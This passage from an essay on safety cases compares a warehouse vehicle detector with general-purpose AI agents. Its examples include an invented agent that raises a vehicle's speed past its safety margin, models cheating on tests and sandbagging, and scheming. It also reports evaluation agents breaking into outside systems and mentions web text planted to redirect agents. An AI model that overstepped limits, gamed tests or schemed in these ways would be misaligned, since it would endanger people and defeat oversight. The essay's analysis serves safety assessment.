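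where x is the unknown failure rate of a faulty shuttle. For all but very short stages, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of n to k:

| Record so far | Highest probability of a failure in the next stage |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| As long as the next stage | 2.6% |
| 10 times as long | 0.37% |
| 100 times as long | 0.04% |

An operator who will accept at most 0.4% per stage can make each stage only a tenth as long as the record so far. Growing the record from 1,000 encounters to a million then takes 73 stages. Doubling the record at each stage takes only ten, but the operator must accept up to 2.6% in each. The first row can't justify carrying passengers, so the first stage needs protection that doesn't depend on the shuttle, such as an attendant with a brake lever.

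If the attendant brakes whenever a pedestrian comes close, the encounters without an accident are evidence about the shuttle and the attendant together. Removing the attendant extends the domain as much as adding a street does, so someone must first reconstruct what the shuttle would have done each time the attendant intervened.

Other extensions differ in how much of the record they leave intact:

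- A second identical shuttle on the same route changes little, provided that the two don't get in each other's way or compete for the same remote assistant.
- A speed limit of 30 instead of 20 km/h doubles the stopping distance from 10.5 to 21.5 metres. A record that shows only that the shuttle stopped in time at 20 km/h is no evidence that the detector finds people at 21.5 metres. If the operator stored the camera images, engineers can replay them and measure how far away it did find them.
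- Evening service takes the detector into conditions where it has no record. The engineers' 90% confidence applied to daylight, so they have to justify a new figure for the dark and start again in the first row of the table.

The operator can limit the damage by changing one condition at a time. If the shuttle adds one evening run with 50 encounters, and the engineers can again justify 90%, it will have 500 evening encounters after ten days. The bound for the eleventh evening is then 0.37%, and only the evening run needs the attendant. If the operator instead added darkness, rain and a new street in the same week, the log would contain few examples of each combination, and the engineers would find it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

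Evidence from operation can also justify shrinking the domain again. BMW's framework includes monitoring cars in use and temporarily deactivating the system on certain stretches of road if the traffic or the system behaves differently from the model. A carmaker can do this within days if it can still switch the function off by location. A bus operator will find it harder to withdraw a shuttle's evening service if passengers have sold their cars because they rely on it.

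## General-purpose models and agents without a fixed operating domain

A shuttle operator can widen the shuttle's operating domain one condition at a time because the shuttle starts with one job on one route. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed task or setting to start from and accepts almost any request a user can put into words. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and running it in a loop. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a loop in which the model either calls a tool or answers the user at each step, and the tool's output becomes part of the text on which the model bases later steps.

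In an invented example, the warehouse operator gives an agent access to its email, its order database and the computer that controls the vehicle, and asks it to sort out the late deliveries. The agent might write to suppliers or rearrange the day's trips. It might also raise the vehicle's speed from 5 km/h to 8 km/h so that it delivers more. The vehicle would then need about 2.3 metres to stop, but its laser scanner stops it only for things within 1.5 metres. The safety argument for the person detector would no longer hold, even though the detector would work as before.

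### A contract that changes with each request

Nobody can write all of an agent's guarantees in advance, because they depend partly on what the user has just asked for. The detector's guarantees are hard to write down, but they stay the same from one encounter to the next. The agent's operational profile also keeps changing, because users decide every day what to delegate, and they delegate harder work as the agent improves.

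The environment also differs in kind, because it includes people who write to the agent, other agents, and the internet. A web page may contain text meant to make the agent do something its user never asked for. People who write such text will use whatever works, so how often it appeared in past records is weak evidence of how often it will appear next month.

On the INSYTE framework of Porter and colleagues, reasonable grades might be:

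| Dimension | Detector in the aisle | Detector in the city | Office agent with internet access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecification | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Adaptiveness | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Environmental diversity | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Environmental dynamism | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Independence from intervention | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Independence from oversight | 4 | 4 | 3 |

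Underspecification measures how much of a system's behaviour engineers have left for it to work out. The detector learned from labelled images, which is level 3, while the agent works mostly from high-level objectives. The city detector is already at the top of the scale on the two environmental dimensions, so the agent can't be graded higher even if its surroundings are harder. The agent differs from the detector mainly in the range and length of its tasks.

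The detector scores higher on autonomy than the agent, because nobody corrects its output while the vehicle is moving, whereas somebody in the office presumably looks at the agent's finished work. Ranking the two by autonomy alone would therefore make the detector look like the more demanding case.

### How required reliability shrinks the task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can handle. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%.

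Safety arguments usually need far more than 80%. How short a task would have to be depends on how success varies with length, and two simple assumptions give a rough idea. Under the first, the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. The second is an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of task length that passes through both of METR's figures. Both treat "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16:

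| Required success | Constant risk per minute | S-shaped curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |
| All but one in a million | 0.08 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

The last row is unrealistic, since no task takes a person three milliseconds. Nobody has measured anything near those rates, so the shape of the curve there is a guess. But the table suggests that splitting work into shorter pieces won't by itself make an agent as reliable as engineers require a brake to be.

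According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%. The reported 35% suggests that many failures depend more on the kind of task than on its length.

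The same report gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An agent that spends 90% of its tasks on monitoring and 10% on such code would succeed 74% of the time. With the shares reversed, it would succeed 30% of the time. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, which would change the profile during measurement.

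Specialists disagree about how much benchmark horizons show. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can handle, because benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. METR's November update, as Newsroom America summarises it, includes tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff found no model-designed evaluation useful. The dispute matters less for safety than for forecasting, because success rates on long tasks are far below 99.9% on either view.

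### Task success is not safety

The agent that raised the vehicle's speed got the deliveries out on time, so a benchmark would count its run as a success. An agent that reports that it found no solution has failed, but usually without hurting anyone. Success rates therefore give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate of harm.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticizes AI developers for equating safety with a system doing what it was meant to do. She points out that in safety engineering, a system's intended behavior can itself be hazardous, so an assessor must ask what harm the system could do while meeting its specification perfectly.

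Models can also succeed in ways their testers did not allow. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating. When METR (2026) later evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it stated that it did not try to assess particular alignment properties in its summary, meaning roughly whether the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

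Engineers could measure harm directly. By the 3 ÷ r rule, they would need 30,000 harmless runs to support the claim that fewer than one run in 10,000 is harmful. Agents can produce that many runs quickly, but someone has to check each one for harm as well as for success, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes per run. The result would apply only to the model version and mixture of requests tested.

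### Arguing from what a model cannot do

Developers of the most capable models have looked for arguments that don't depend on a failure rate. One is the inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a certain harm. If this is true under all circumstances, the failure probability is zero for every input, so the contract doesn't need an operational profile describing how often each circumstance occurs. A proof would also remove that need, but the evidence for an inability argument consists of tests.

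Google DeepMind published such an argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and it has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how its developers run and watch it.
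2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, because it did poorly on tests of both.

If both steps hold, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The argument doesn't have to settle the harder question of what the model is inclined to do. But the first step is still specific to an environment, because how much stealth a model needs depends on who monitors it, what it is allowed to access, and how much damage a single action can do.

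### What an outside review found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for doubts, called defeaters, until no credible one remains that could change the conclusion. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the case separately, checked each logical step, worked out their own routes to severe harm, and built three counter-cases arguing that the safety case was inadequate. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

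Much of the information the reviewers found missing from the safety case concerns the setting. The case covers "internal deployment" at Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world depends on, but it doesn't specify which teams would use the model, for what, or under whose supervision. It also leaves open whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory, and it doesn't define severe harm. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

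The reviewers challenged the first step with historical examples. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both incidents required only access to a privileged system and a failure of the ordinary checks, without any stealth. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Even so, the CrowdStrike crash shows that a single change can do enormous damage, so a scheming model with similar access might have to evade the checks only once.

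Barrett and colleagues found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness.

They also doubted that human oversight of AI would work as well as oversight of employees, since models act faster and produce more than people can check. According to OpenAI's figures, its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

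Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because its developers can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the case. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin before training and continue until the system is withdrawn. That seems right, although engine makers understand how a design decision affects a fan blade much better than anyone understands how a training decision affects a model's stealth.

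### Why inability arguments expire

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain capabilities holds only until the model acquires them. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth are also useful in a product, so the developer is working to create capabilities that the argument assumes are absent. They ask for the argument to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

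How long the argument holds depends on how fast models improve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a report in which METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A margin that would have lasted twelve months at the old pace would now last about six, or between four and nine across the range. The estimate is weak evidence, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the support that METR considered most useful, and because it doesn't measure stealth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to notice when a margin has gone.

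A three-month review would use half of a six-month margin. The review of Google DeepMind's argument appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model card also assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. Faster progress makes this assumption riskier unless the developer tests more often or lowers the thresholds.

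### When a model recognises the test

The person detector responds to an image the same way in a test and in real use, but a general-purpose model may be able to tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. It might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any proof against sandbagging among the gaps in Google DeepMind's case.

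The mere possibility weakens a good test result considerably. Suppose a model without a dangerous capability gets a low score 95% of the time, and a model with the capability gets one 5% of the time if it tries. An assessor who starts at even odds and sees a low score can be 95% confident that the capability is absent. If the assessor thinks a capable model would sandbag half the time, its chance of a low score rises from 5% to 52.5%, and the confidence falls to 64%. (The numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues made comparisons of this kind but published only verbal grades, because they considered the probabilities too subjective.)

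The difficulty is worst for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs some of it to recognise a test. If a model really lacks it, the other tests are more trustworthy. But a low score is much less informative than a high one, because a model that hides its situational awareness would also be expected to score low.

More testing of the same kind doesn't help. If half of the situations a model meets are tests and it correctly classifies 90% of all situations as tests or real use, the total variation distance between tests and use is at least 0.8, and the earlier shift bound then allows almost any failure rate in use. Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic by including real websites, plausible files and ordinary tools, but more realistic test environments take more care to isolate from the real world.

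### When the test is not sealed off

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. When evaluators test a model's hacking skills, they normally assume that every system it can reach belongs to the test, so they can ask it to break into whatever it finds without hurting anyone. The misconfiguration violated this assumption, which is one of the contract's assumptions A. Without it, the same behaviour is an intrusion.

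OpenAI had a similar incident the same month, when its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The premise that the runs were independent also failed here, because evaluators can't treat 1,200 runs as independent trials if the agents are exchanging messages.

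Both premises concern networks and permissions, which engineers can check by conventional means, just as the warehouse operator can check the fence for gaps. These failures are therefore easier to prevent than most problems in this field. A developer also has to treat a test's isolation as a safety claim that needs its own evidence, and keep checking it while a capable agent is looking for ways around it.

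A safety case that covers only release to customers would have missed both incidents, which happened during evaluation. OpenAI has applied a condition even earlier, to training. The Associated Press reported that when the company paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A safety case for training would have to set out the grounds for that confidence, including what an agent can reach during training. The developer would have to write it before knowing what the finished model can do, so an inability argument would have to rest on a forecast.

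### Drawing a boundary around a general system

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 to extend the operational design domain from vehicles to AI in general. She argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model without one, because the model has too many applications. Her version describes the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm can arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability) and the assets at stake. Assessors would then evaluate the risks of each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general.

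One objection is that people buy a general-purpose agent because they don't want to list its uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the broader point that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas generative and agentic AI have the opposite characteristics.

Khlaaf's proposal is compatible with the objection, because it requires no safety argument for the model itself. The warehouse operator could define one use, in which the agent drafts replies to suppliers, reads the order database and has no connection to the vehicle. A safety argument for that use seems feasible, but the restriction removes most of the agent's generality. The operator must still show that the agent stays within the defined use, and Khlaaf leaves estimating the likelihood of each harm to future work.

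In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing such limits during operation. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs from room to room. The first layer checks the plan against the user's wishes, rules and ethics before the robot collects any sensor data. The second uses sensor data to check whether the robot is inside its ODD, and sets how much it may do before the next checkpoint. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves. They argue that no single check can replace these layers, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time.

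If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability that the system is safe ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 99.9% for each layer, this gives at least 99.7%. Unlike the three voting sensors in the BMW example, the layers don't back each other up, so a failure in any layer counts as a failure of the system. Bensalem and colleagues add a sharper bound that includes the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but as printed it can be too optimistic. For example, if all three layers rely on one language model and fail only together, in 1% of runs, the system is safe in 99% of runs, but the formula gives 100%. They recognise a shared model as an unsolved problem, along with drifting conditions and estimating p₁, p₂ and p₃ from runs in which each step depends on the previous one.

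The paper also acknowledges that its design covers only single agents. The first layer checks whether a human has authorised the plan, but nothing checks messages from other agents, so the design would not cover the Hugging Face incident. The paper suggests adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person.

An ODD check is conceivable for the care robot, since sensors can measure light and a database can record which rooms are closed. The office agent would need to know whether an email is honest or a web page is meant to mislead it, which no sensor can measure. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, consider the unpredictable environment the main reliability problem for agents. They propose detecting unfamiliar inputs and showing a human operator what is going on inside the system, so that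 the operator can decide whether to intervene. Their example is an agent that watches for hydrogen leaks while a ship is refuelling. "Unfamiliar" has a fairly clear meaning there, but a much less clear one for a model trained on a large part of the internet. They also exclude hostile inputs.

An operator can limit an agent's actions even without being able to limit the situations it will encounter. If the vehicle's controller has a fixed limit of 5 km/h that no software can change, the safety argument for the aisle holds whatever the agent reads or decides. The same reasoning applies to blocking payments above a certain sum or the deletion of backups, provided that someone has anticipated the harm and that it passes through a point the operator controls.

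The list of permitted tools is a poor substitute for such a limit. A command line counts as one tool, but an agent can use it to do almost anything that the computer and its network connections allow. Limiting actions also does not help much when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action, such as an email that gives a supplier wrong instructions for storing a chemical. A checker would have to understand chemistry to block that email and let the others through, and the operator would then need a safety argument for the checker.
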